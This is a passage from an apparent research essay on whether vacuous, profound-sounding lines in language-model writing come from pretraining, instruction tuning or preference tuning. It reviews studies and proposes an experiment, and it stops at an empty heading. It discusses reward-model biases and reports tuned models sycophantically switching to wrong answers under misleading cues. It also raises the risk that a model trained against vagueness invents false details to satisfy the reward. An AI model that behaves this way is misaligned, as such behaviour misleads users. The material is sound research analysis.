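Together, the habit and the bonus add 27.5 points. The bonus accounts for 23.0 of those points (84%) if we add it after the habit, but only 3.1 (11%) if we add it first. Neither order is more correct, because most of the increase requires both causes.

The order doesn't matter on the scale of log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). The bonus adds 2 and the habit adds 2.35, whether or not the other is present. Researchers can therefore report how much each stage of training changes the log-odds, even though they can't divide the vacuous answers between the stages.

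They should do this separately for each kind of prompt. Suppose the rate before tuning is 1% for emails and 50% for sermons. The same bonus raises these to 7% and 88%, increasing the odds by a factor of 7.4 in each case. But if there are equal numbers of each, the overall rate rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, and its odds increase by a factor of only 2.6.

### Raters who like familiar text

A reward can also encourage stock phrases without favoring emptiness as such. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, a preference for text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

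r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally useful, any positive α makes the more likely ones even more likely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve this bias, because the preferences it is estimated from are biased.

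Zhang and colleagues tested for this using HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. When the difference in probability increased by one standard deviation, the odds that the more probable answer was rated more helpful rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. In four other preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52–62% of pairs.

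Raters may have had good reasons for some of these choices, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clear answer may well be more predictable. The evidence for a preference is good, but the sharpening it causes could be much weaker than it first appears. The estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token is equivalent to about 0.003 in the formula, so with β = 0.1, γ would be about 1.03 instead of 6.7.

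Typicality bias would work against a vacuous sentence like "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which is very improbable text, but it could make a stock aphorism much more common. Suppose a model ends 1% of its letters with one particular aphorism and the rest with 990 different plain sentences, each with a probability of 0.1%. If all the endings are equally useful and γ is 2, the aphorism's share rises to 9%. It gains because the model always words it the same way, and a plain sentence that started at 1% would gain just as much. The bias could also help explain why people preferred the tuned models' pleasant, conventional poems.

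### Biases that survive correction

Developers have known about some reward biases for years but have struggled to correct them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. An older model favored long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalized length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

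All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". This could give vacuous profundity an advantage, since aphorisms rarely contain hedges. A letter that says "I don't know what to say" might score lower than one that ends with a confident but empty line.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias by finding a direction in the model's internal vectors that represented it and deleting that component. This reduced the biases involving length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list. It didn't work well for agreement with users, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. They also found no simple correction for reward models' sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models. They didn't test vagueness, and a single direction may not capture emptiness that depends on the rest of the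 text.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama 3.2 model with a reward that penalized length. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy did not change when they trained the model without the penalty, so the penalty caused the harm.

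They also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction works or shifts the problem elsewhere. To find out, researchers have to train a model with the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to select among a model's answers, and then check for other faults. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that a correction had fully succeeded.

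Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their remedy only on fixed answers, so it's unclear what a model trained with the corrected reward would write. An obvious risk is that it would invent details. For example, a model that loses reward for vague letters of condolence might learn to make up a specific memory of the dead person.

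## Swapping instruction data between pretrained models

Preference tuning acts on tendencies a model already has, which may come from pretraining or from the instruction data in SFT. Studying one finished model can't reveal which, because it has had only one pretraining run and one set of instruction data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two sources by fine-tuning each of two pretrained models on both its own instruction data and the other's, a method they call cross-tuning.

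Researchers swapped instruction data between pretrained models to study cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They concluded that the biases come mainly from pretraining, but their results support only a weaker claim. Still, swapping the data is the strongest design so far for attributing a habit to a stage of training, and researchers could use it to study vacuous profundity.

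### Training the same model three times

The pretrained models were the Allen Institute's OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B. Each already had a version tuned on public data. OLMo's was tuned on Tülu 2, a curated set of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5's on Flan, which turns more than 1,000 language tasks into single questions with answers.

Before swapping the data, Itzhak and colleagues measured how much the biases vary with the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters. They fine-tuned each model on its own data with three seeds, and later did the same for the swapped pairs. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

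They tested every model for 32 biases. Thirty came from an existing benchmark with 1,000 test cases per bias, in which the model makes decisions as a manager. To test for anchoring, for example, the model decides what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol, once directly and once after being asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score compares the two answers. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the model errs in the way people usually do.

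The scores varied a good deal between seeds, with an average standard deviation of about 0.1. On status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, the three versions of OLMo trained on Tülu 2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so a study that used only one seed could have reported an effect in either direction. Averaging over seeds helped, but the averages still correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with the scores of the developers' own tuned versions.

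If the rate of vacuous profundity varies substantially between seeds, a small rise could be due to chance in comparisons with only one training run per model, like those of Llama 2 and Olmo 3.

### Which biases stayed with the pretrained model

The swap gives four combinations of model and data. These are the average scores over three seeds for three of the biases:

| Bias | OLMo, Tülu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tülu 2 | T5, Flan |
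|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Status quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The framing effect is a tendency to respond differently to the same facts when they are worded differently, such as a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. Each of the six OLMo models showed it more strongly than any of the six T5 models. Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The pretrained model also made a difference here, of about 0.3, while the instruction data made almost none. For status quo bias, the pretrained model and the instruction data each seem to make a difference of about 0.2, but results vary too much between seeds for either difference to be reliable.

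These are some of the clearer cases. To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked whether the points group better by pretrained model or by instruction data. One of their measures is the silhouette score,

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a model's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the other group. A model at a distance of 1.0 from its own group and 1.5 from the other has a score of 0.33. The average score was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Only the grouping by pretrained model was significantly better than chance. When the researchers used the scores for individual scenarios instead, both groupings were significant, at 0.066 and 0.034.

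The pretrained model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but a score of 0.104 is low. Two models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than two with the same pretraining. The corresponding difference for instruction data was 4%.

Itzhak and colleagues found a similar pattern in six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with silhouette scores of 0.096 when the models were grouped by pretraining and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. This is weak support, since there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three. Even if grouping by pretraining scored highest of the ten, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

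### What the experiment leaves open

The reduced training probably made instruction data look less important than it is. Google's full version of T5 with Flan had a belief bias of 0.50, compared with 0.10 for the smaller runs, and a framing effect of 0.44, compared with 0.11. OLMo's original tuned version had a framing effect of 0.35, so the developers' own versions of the two models rank in the opposite order from the table on this measure.

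In reward models, the influence of pretraining also depends on the amount of later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes training reward models built on Llama and Gemma with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs. The difference between the two groups' values narrowed with more data, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Any estimate of how much pretraining matters may therefore hold only for a particular amount of tuning.

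The swap also compares whole pretrained models, and OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining data. Size or architecture could therefore explain the result. Isolating the effect of the data would require pretraining the same architecture on two different corpora, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, nevertheless cites the experiment for the claim that models inherit biases from human errors in their pretraining data.

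An effect of pretraining also doesn't mean that the base model already shows the bias. Before tuning, the belief bias was only 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues would say that the bias was latent, and that tuning brought it out in a direction set by pretraining. The base models may instead have been unable to do the task. They scored 29% and 23% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, and a model that guesses shows no bias. Vacuous profundity should be easier than belief bias to measure in base models, since they can write prose without understanding a questionnaire.

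### Reading the four cells for vacuous profundity

Suppose researchers cross-tune models A and B on instruction datasets 1 and 2, then measure the share of answers that end with a vacuous line. These invented results show what they might find:

| Pattern | A, dataset 1 | A, dataset 2 | B, dataset 1 | B, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining effect | 25% | 25% | 8% | 8% |
| Tuning effect | 8% | 25% | 8% | 25% |
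| Both, acting independently | 8% | 25% | 2% | 8% |
| Interaction | 8% | 25% | 8% | 8% |

If pretraining causes vacuous profundity, its rate depends on the pretrained model and stays the same when the instruction data are swapped, as the imitation hypothesis predicts, but if tuning causes it, the rate changes with the instruction data.

When the pretrained model and the instruction data act independently, dataset 2 adds 17 percentage points for model A and 6 for model B. These unequal gains are not an interaction, because dataset 2 multiplies the odds by about four for both models, so the effects of model and dataset add on the log-odds scale. The last row does show an interaction, since dataset 2 raises the rate for A and leaves it unchanged for B. This could happen if dataset 2 strengthened a tendency that A had learned from thousands of sermons and B had never learned.

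Comparing the four cells can explain only why the tuned models differ. If both datasets contained the same number of empty closing lines, all four rates might be 25%. Swapping the data would then have no effect, even if tuning had caused nearly all of the vacuous endings. Researchers would therefore also need to test A and B before tuning. Rates of 1% before tuning would point to tuning as the cause, and rates of 25% would point to pretraining.

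### Preference data and answers in prose

Itzhak and colleagues varied only instruction data, but preference tuning is the main suspected cause of vacuous profundity. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the preference data in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They trained a Qwen2.5 model and a Llama 3.1 model separately on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They trained each combination of model and dataset once with DPO and once with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF.

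Murthy and colleagues had the models choose which of eight phrases someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on being informative than training on HH-RLHF did, but the differences between Qwen and Llama persisted. Murthy and colleagues suggest that the base model and its pretraining data matter more than the feedback. But they started from the Instruct versions, so Alibaba's and Meta's earlier post-training could also explain the differences.

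RLHF would complicate a swap of preference data because the reward model is also built on a pretrained model. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models slightly favor text from the model they were built on, regardless of the preference data used to train them. DPO would avoid this problem.

The bias tests are also limited because they score choices between fixed options. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used a similar crossed design but examined free prose, and got nearly the opposite result. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on each of two instruction datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. They asked the models 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

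The instruction data largely determined the stance. On immigration, WildChat shifted the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers toward neutral by 38 percentage points. Alpaca shifted them only 1 point toward neutral and 15 points toward support. These shifts match the datasets, where 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues trained all the weights, studied opinions instead of biases and scored prose instead of choices. Any of these differences could explain why instruction data mattered more in their experiment. Vacuous closing lines are also prose, and a model could copy them from its training examples, so their experiment may be more relevant to such lines.

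Further training on standard preference data barely changed the models' stances. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mostly in tone, length and style. DPO could change the models' stances considerably when they trained on pairs of answers written to take opposite positions. Vacuous profundity is largely a matter of style, so standard preference data could still affect it.

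### A habit that most base models lack

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied whether a misleading cue makes models abandon a correct answer. The cue might be a user's remark that the answer is C, or a fabricated earlier reply from the model itself. They tested seven kinds of cue on the base and tuned versions of five models. The table shows how often the model switched to the wrong answer that the cue suggested, out of all the cases where it either did so or kept its correct answer:

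| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 3,173 (0.3%) | 5,953 of 12,686 (47%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 of 3,987 (1.6%) | 5,222 of 16,458 (32%) |
| Mistral 7B | 95 of 1,437 (6.6%) | 5,626 of 11,290 (50%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 of 3,707 (7.6%) | 7,146 of 11,046 (65%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 of 10,248 (54%) | 3,677 of 15,583 (24%) |

Gupta and colleagues compare raw counts, which exaggerates the contrast because the base models had far fewer usable cases. The tuned versions still switched at a much higher rate than the base versions, except for Qwen2.5, whose base version switched at more than twice the rate of its tuned one.

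They also looked for a direction in each model's internal vectors that separates cases where the tuned model followed the cue from cases where it resisted. In the four other base models, the cue itself contributed only a weak signal, and tuning made the signal three to five times as strong. In OLMo 2, most of the change in behavior came with SFT.

So tuning seems to produce most of this habit, while pretraining influenced the biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured more than tuning did. The origin of one habit therefore doesn't reliably indicate the origin of another, and neither result shows where vacuous profundity comes from.

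### Base models that learned from tuned models

Qwen2.5's base model may be an exception because tuned models helped make its pretraining data. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba used its earlier Qwen2-Instruct models to score text quality and balance subjects. It also used two tuned Qwen2 models to generate synthetic text, mainly on math, code and general knowledge, and filtered that text with reward models. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for Qwen2.5's behavior, but their experiment couldn't test it.

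Other developers also add synthetic text to their training data. *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) reports that Tencent filtered synthetic instructions and answers with a critique model, then added them to its training corpus. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese models, used three tuned Qwen2.5 models to write a synthetic corpus that supplements web text.

Some contamination is accidental. *SynthSentry* (2026) argues that developers must assume any large web crawl contains an unknown amount of model-written text. This text is hard to remove because, as *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) points out, nobody can be certain where an individual example came from.

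Contamination can make a habit from post-training look like one from human writing. Suppose a base model trained only on human text ends 1% of its letters with a vacuous line, a contaminated base model ends 6% that way, and the contaminated model's tuned version ends 12% that way. Five of the contaminated model's six percentage points come from the post-training of earlier models. A researcher who tests only that model and its tuned version would see that half of the final rate was there before tuning and wrongly credit all of that half to human authors.

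The same mistake can affect cross-tuning, where a difference between two pretrained models may only mean that one was trained on more chatbot text. T5 was released in 2020, before chatbot text was common on the web, while OLMo 7B was released in 2024.

Contamination could also make a base model less vacuous. In *FineInstructions* (2026), researchers pretrained models from scratch on synthetic questions and answers, so it is unclear whether the results count as base models. A judge model scored the answers out of five, with the top score for those without "extraneous, vague, or repetitive content", and the researchers kept only answers that scored at least four. If the judge gave vague answers lower scores, the training data would have contained less vague writing than ordinary web pages do.

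Older base models such as T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2 avoid most of this problem. Researchers could tune one on modern instruction and preference data to see whether vacuous profundity appears in a model that has never learned from a chatbot. But old models write badly. Their letters may become incoherent before they reach a closing line, so a low rate of vacuous endings might only reflect poor writing. A result from a small 2019 model also might not hold for a much larger one today.

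A new model pretrained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could write better, but pretraining is expensive, and the model would lack information about later events. The researchers would also need crawls archived before that date, because a page dated 2021 could have changed before a crawler copied it in 2025.

A cheaper approach would be to pretrain two small models on the same human writing, add a known amount of a tuned model's prose to the training data of one, and compare how often each writes a vacuous line. Researchers could use text like that in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), where Mistral's tuned 7-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic text, including textbook chapters.

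## An experiment that could attribute vacuous profundity to a training stage

Eight kinds of study bear on the origin of vacuous profundity, and each has a gap that keeps it from attributing the habit to a stage of training:

| Case | Measurement | Stages compared | Source of the text | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of profundity (Herrera-Berg and colleagues) | Ratings of 50 given sentences | Llama 2 base and chat | None; the models only gave ratings | SFT and RLHF changed together |
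| Shopping assistants (*Machine Bullshit*) | Replies that an LLM judge called empty | Before and after an added round of RLHF | Role-played conversations | The starting models had probably been through post-training, and people barely agree on the label |
| Poems (West and Potts) | Originality, pleasantness and preference | Llama 3.1 base and finished tuned models | A plain request for four lines | An original line can be empty, and the study discarded badly formed poems |
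| Variety in Olmo 3 (Karouzos and colleagues) | Similarity of 16 answers | Base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | The same prompts and sampling settings for all | Variety is not depth, and data and method changed together |
| Grammar (Reinhart and colleagues) | Rates of 66 features | Llama 3 base and Instruct | Continuations of human texts | Only the tuned models got written instructions |
| Literary and mystical text (several authors) | Critics' examples, ratings of nonsense, phases of dialogues | Mostly none | Story requests and models talking to themselves | No base model for comparison |
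| Reward models (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Preference for vague and jargon-heavy answers | None | Answers rewritten by GPT-4o | No language model trained on the rewards |
| Swapped instruction data (Itzhak and colleagues) | 32 cognitive biases | Two pretrained models, each with two SFT datasets | Mostly choices between fixed options | No preference tuning, and the pretrained models differ in size and architecture |

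None of them combines text the models wrote themselves, a reliable score for emptiness, and checkpoints from before and after every training stage. A university group could combine all three, since the checkpoints and most of the training data are public and the models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Prompts that invite depth and prompts that don't

The imitation, creation and amplification hypotheses make different predictions about where vacuous profundity will appear, so the experiment needs two kinds of prompt. About 200 prompts would invite depth by asking for a sermon, a wedding speech, a letter of condolence or a short essay on time. Another 200 would ask for things like an email about parking, instructions for descaling a kettle or a summary of a meeting.

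Testing only one kind of prompt would be risky, because a few added words can greatly change a model's rate without any further training. On political questions in *Machine Bullshit*, a prefix that gave the model a left- or right-leaning viewpoint raised the rate of empty rhetoric from 4% to 36% in Llama 3.3 70B and from 9% to 32% in Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Each prompt also needs a human text of the same genre, to show how empty writing in that genre normally is. These texts should date from before ChatGPT's release, because people recruited online today may submit a model's work as their own.

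Some of the prompts may have appeared in the models' training data. Karouzos and colleagues checked for this by searching Olmo 3's post-training data for runs of 13 tokens that also appeared in their test items. The overlap was 2% or less for nine of their 15 tasks, including story writing, and 7–30% for the other six. The new prompts would need the same check. The human openings would also need to be checked against the pretraining data, since the output of a base model that had memorized a famous eulogy would look very human.

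### Following the habit through training

Part of the experiment requires no training. The Allen Institute has published checkpoints of both Olmo 3 7B and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, so researchers can generate texts from the base, SFT, DPO and final versions and see at which stage the rate of vacuous profundity changes.

Experimenters can also check the SFT data for vacuous endings. If people examined 500 SFT examples and found vacuous endings in 4% of them, but the SFT model wrote such endings 12% of the time, copying alone would not explain the model's higher rate. The experimenters would then examine the base model's tendency to write such endings.

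Researchers would fine-tune each base model, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1, separately on each SFT dataset to distinguish the pretrained model's influence from that of the instruction data. The models are much closer in size and architecture than the OLMo and T5 models in the earlier swap. Both were released after chatbot text had spread across the web, so adding an older base model would help check for contamination.

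The new training runs must be long enough to be representative. Itzhak and colleagues accepted their reduced runs after confirming that these achieved at least 85% of the original tuning's improvement on the MMLU exam. But an exam score is a poor guide to prose style, so it would be better to check whether Llama 3.1, retrained on Tülu 3's SFT data, writes vacuous endings about as often as the published Tülu 3 SFT model. If it writes far fewer, the training was too short, and the experiment will understate the effect of the instruction data.

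Each combination of model and data also needs several runs. In the bias experiment, bias scores varied slightly more between random seeds than exam scores did, so a stylistic habit may also vary between runs. Suppose the share of vacuous endings has a standard deviation of five percentage points between runs. With three runs per combination, the difference between two combinations would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, however many texts the researchers read. Five runs would reduce it to about 7.

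### Preference tuning with a penalty

Cross-tuning leaves out preference tuning, the stage most suspected of causing vacuous profundity. To test that stage, researchers would make three copies of one SFT model and train them with DPO. The first copy would train on ordinary preference pairs. The second, the penalty copy, would also train on extra pairs in which the preferred answer has a plain last line and the rejected answer has a vacuous one. The third, a control, would train on the ordinary pairs and the same extra pairs, but with plain last lines on both answers, to show what the extra training does without a penalty.

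Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar recipe to correct reward models, but they had GPT-4o rewrite only the rejected answer. A model could therefore learn to avoid traces of GPT-4o's editing instead of vagueness. If GPT-4o writes the last line of both answers, its style no longer distinguishes the rejected answer. Their recipe also mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers, to keep the training data from becoming too unusual, and this precaution is worth keeping.

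A penalty can also be too strong. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that a good reward model would prefer a feature about as often as people do, and that rate is rarely zero. Their correction made the reward models' choices less like people's on list formatting and agreement with users, because the models hadn't favored either feature more than people did. People may likewise want some condolence letters to end with a warm line that says very little.

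Varying the strength of the penalty would make the experiment more informative. Suppose researchers use RLHF instead of DPO and subtract λ from the reward of every vacuous answer. If the original reward gave such answers a bonus of d, and β is the weight on staying close to the SFT model, the formula for the optimum becomes

odds after tuning = odds before tuning × exp((d − λ) / β).

With a rate of 5% before tuning and d/β = 2, the results would be:

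| λ/β | Vacuous answers after tuning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.7% |

The penalty that returns the rate to its SFT level is an estimate of the bonus. Real training usually stops before the optimum, so the estimate would be rough.

An LLM judge would have to apply this penalty during training, and a different judge should score the results. A model trained against one judge will tend to write more of the empty lines that judge misses, so the first judge's count could fall while the text stayed just as empty.

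Liang and colleagues found some evidence that the benefit of hindsight feedback carried over to other tasks. Leaving sermons out of the penalty pairs would test whether a penalty learned on letters and emails also carries over to sermons.

Researchers can also compare the checkpoints without having them generate text. They can give each checkpoint the same letter with two possible last lines, one vacuous and one plain, and compare the lines' log-probabilities (natural logarithms of their probabilities). Suppose the vacuous and plain lines score −40 and −38 under the SFT model, and −37 and −39 under the DPO model. The difference has gone from −2 to +2, so DPO has multiplied the ratio of the vacuous line's probability to the plain line's by e⁴, or about 55.

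This would help when the base model writes too few vacuous endings for a count to be useful, because the log-probabilities could still show that it favours such endings and that tuning strengthens the preference. Human writers should produce both lines, because lines taken from the tuned model's output would be more probable under that model.

### Getting comparable text from every checkpoint

If a base model continues an essay and a tuned model answers a chat message, differences between their texts could come from the format rather than the training. Every checkpoint should therefore write in the same three formats: continuing a human opening, writing a new text after three finished examples, and filling in the answer in a question-and-answer transcript. The tuned models would also write in their usual chat format, since that's how people use them.

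The choice of finished examples matters because a base model imitates their endings as well as their form. If three sample letters all end with an aphorism, the fourth probably will too. Researchers could test each model with two sets of human-written examples, one with plain endings and one with aphorisms, and measure how much its rate of vacuous profundity changes.

The experimenters also need a rule for where a text ends, because a base model may finish a letter and go on to an unrelated document. If each example ends with the same marker, they can cut the output at that marker and score the last sentence before it.

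Temperature and other sampling settings affect base and tuned models differently, so no single choice is fair to both. The main comparison could use the same settings for every model. It could then be repeated with each developer's recommended settings, and again with temperatures that equalize the models' average next-token entropy. West and Potts used temperature to account for entropy differences when they tested models on random numbers, and the tuned models' bias persisted.

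### Texts that fall apart

Some base texts will make no sense as a whole, and how researchers count them can reverse the result. Suppose they collect 100 texts from each model:

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| All texts | 100 | 100 |
| Incoherent texts | 40 | 0 |
| Coherent texts with a vacuous ending | 12 | 18 |
| Vacuous share of all texts | 12% | 18% |
| Vacuous share of coherent texts | 20% | 18% |

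Tuning made vacuous endings 50% more common as a share of all texts, but slightly rarer as a share of coherent texts. The first measure describes what a user would see, but it counts the base model's 40 texts that never reached a proper ending as not vacuous. The second leaves those texts out, but the base model's 60 coherent texts may be on easier or more conventional subjects than the tuned model's.

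Researchers should report both shares and the number of incoherent texts. They can also calculate a range for the base rate. It would be 12% if none of the 40 incoherent texts would have had a vacuous ending had they been coherent, and 52% if all of them would have. The tuned model's 18% is within that range, so these results couldn't show whether tuning raised or lowered the rate. If only ten base texts were incoherent in another format, with 12 vacuous endings again, the range would narrow to 12–22%. It is therefore worth spending time on elicitation before scoring the texts.

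Length can mislead in a similar way. If each sentence has a 2% chance of being vacuous, a letter of ten sentences has an 18% chance of containing at least one vacuous sentence, and a letter of 25 has a 40% chance. A tuned model that wrote longer letters would therefore seem emptier even if its sentences were no more likely to be vacuous. Scoring only the last sentence gives each text one chance to be counted as vacuous, but it misses vacuous lines elsewhere. Scoring a smaller sample of randomly chosen sentences could cover those.

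A text's length may affect even its last sentence, so researchers should also compare base and tuned texts of about the same length. They would still need the unmatched comparison, because tuning may produce vacuous endings by making answers continue after the useful part is over, and matching for length would hide that effect.

### Scoring by paraphrase

The human raters in *Machine Bullshit* explained each decision in a sentence or two, but the researchers used the explanations only to exclude careless participants. Written explanations would probably be a better measure of vacuous profundity than yes-or-no answers.

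Three people would read each text and state the claim in its last sentence in plain words, or write "none". If the sentence is a request or a question, they would restate that instead, because "Call me on Sunday" makes no claim but isn't vacuous. A fourth person, who hasn't seen the text, would then decide whether at least two of the answers mean the same thing.

"Grief is love with nowhere to go" would probably pass, since most people would write something like "We grieve because we still love the person who died." The sentence "In the silence between heartbeats, forever learns our names" might get three different answers, such as "Love lasts", "God knows us" and "none", and would therefore fail.

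The people who paraphrase would also write down anything the line helped them understand. A poetic image can do that without making a claim, and in that case it shouldn't count as vacuous.

One group of people should try to paraphrase the lines and another should judge whether they seem deep, because someone who has just failed to paraphrase a line is unlikely to call it profound. West and Potts likewise used separate tasks for originality, pleasantness and preference to avoid leading their participants.

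People use rating scales differently, so the raters would also see some of the randomly generated sentences and mundane truths from Pennycook and colleagues' experiments. An ending would count as seeming deep if its average rating was above the midpoint between the average ratings of those two kinds of sentence. In the experiment that used both kinds, the midpoint would have been about 2.1. An ending would be vacuously profound if it seemed deep by this test and failed the paraphrase test.

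The weakness of this method is that generous readers can find a meaning in almost anything, especially with a whole letter as context. To check for this, researchers could also put some of the random sentences at the end of ordinary letters. If people's paraphrases of them often agreed, the test would be too lenient.

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote a text. Openings such as "Certainly!" and heavy use of bullet points reveal tuned models, so researchers would remove them from all the texts and mix the human-written texts with the models' texts. After the ratings, they could ask raters to guess the source of each text and report how often the guesses were right. Researchers should first test the procedure on about 50 texts. If raters agree no better than they did about empty rhetoric, the task needs changing before the main experiment.

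### Correcting the judge

People can't read every combination of checkpoint, format and sampling setting, so an LLM judge would have to score most of the texts. Its mistakes could create a difference between two models that doesn't exist. Suppose 10% of endings are truly vacuous in both models. The judge detects 90% of these, but it also flags 5% of the base model's other endings and 25% of the tuned model's, perhaps because it confuses warmth with emptiness:

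| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous endings that the judge detects | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Other endings that the judge flags | 4.5% | 22.5% |
| Vacuous rate according to the judge | 13.5% | 31.5% |

The judge would report that tuning more than doubled the rate, although nothing had changed.

Judging mistakes that are equally common for both models only shrink the measured difference between them. Suppose the true rates of vacuous endings were 10% and 20%, and the judge caught 90% of those endings and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It would report rates of 13.5% and 22%, and detecting that difference would take about 310 texts per model instead of 200.

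Overall agreement with people is a poor test of a judge. If 10% of endings are vacuous, a judge that never flags any will agree with people 90% of the time. In *Machine Bullshit*, the judge agreed with the majority about weasel words on 83.3% of replies, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.21. Researchers should instead measure how many vacuous endings the judge misses and how many non-vacuous ones it flags for each checkpoint.

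A simple correction is to have people score 200 randomly chosen texts from each checkpoint, then subtract the judge's average excess over the human scores from its rate for that checkpoint. In the example, the excess would be about 3.5 points for the base model and 21.5 for the tuned one, and both corrected rates would be about 10%.

But the correction adds its own uncertainty. For the base model, where the judge is fairly accurate, the corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 3 points if the judge had scored thousands of texts. That is slightly better than the margin of about 4 points from the 200 human scores alone. For the tuned model, the margin would be about 6 points, which is worse than using only the human scores. A judge is worth using only if it makes few mistakes on every checkpoint.

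The judge's instructions should include examples of vacuous sentences, because such examples helped GPT-4 in the rating experiment. The examples must not come from the texts being tested.

### How many texts

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

texts. For rates of 10% and 20%, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or roughly 200. Smaller differences need many more. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 680 texts per model, and telling 1% from 3%, which might be realistic for emails about parking, takes about 760.

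These figures assume that the texts are independent, which ten letters written from the same prompt are not. If the prompt mentions a dead sailor, several of the letters may end with a line about the sea. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much alike texts from the same prompt are in this respect, from 0 for no more than any two texts to 1 for complete agreement. With m texts per prompt, the number needed grows by a factor of

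1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With ten texts per prompt and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 200 texts become 560, from 56 prompts. With two texts per prompt, the factor is only 1.2, so 200 texts become 240, from 120 prompts. Writing more prompts is better than drawing more samples from each, because human reading costs far more than generating text. Every model gets the same prompts, so comparing the models' answers prompt by prompt could reduce these numbers somewhat.

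The 200 prompts of each kind would therefore be enough to detect a doubling from 10% to 20%, with one text per prompt. Four checkpoints and the human writers would supply 2,000 texts in all. If each text needs three paraphrases at two minutes each, three ratings of depth at one minute each, and one minute to compare the paraphrases, the work would take ten minutes per text, or about 330 hours in total. At $15 an hour, the rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid, this would cost $5,000. Having people score the four checkpoints in all three formats and at all three sampling settings would require 14,400 texts and cost $36,000, not including the models from the new training runs.

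### Reading the results

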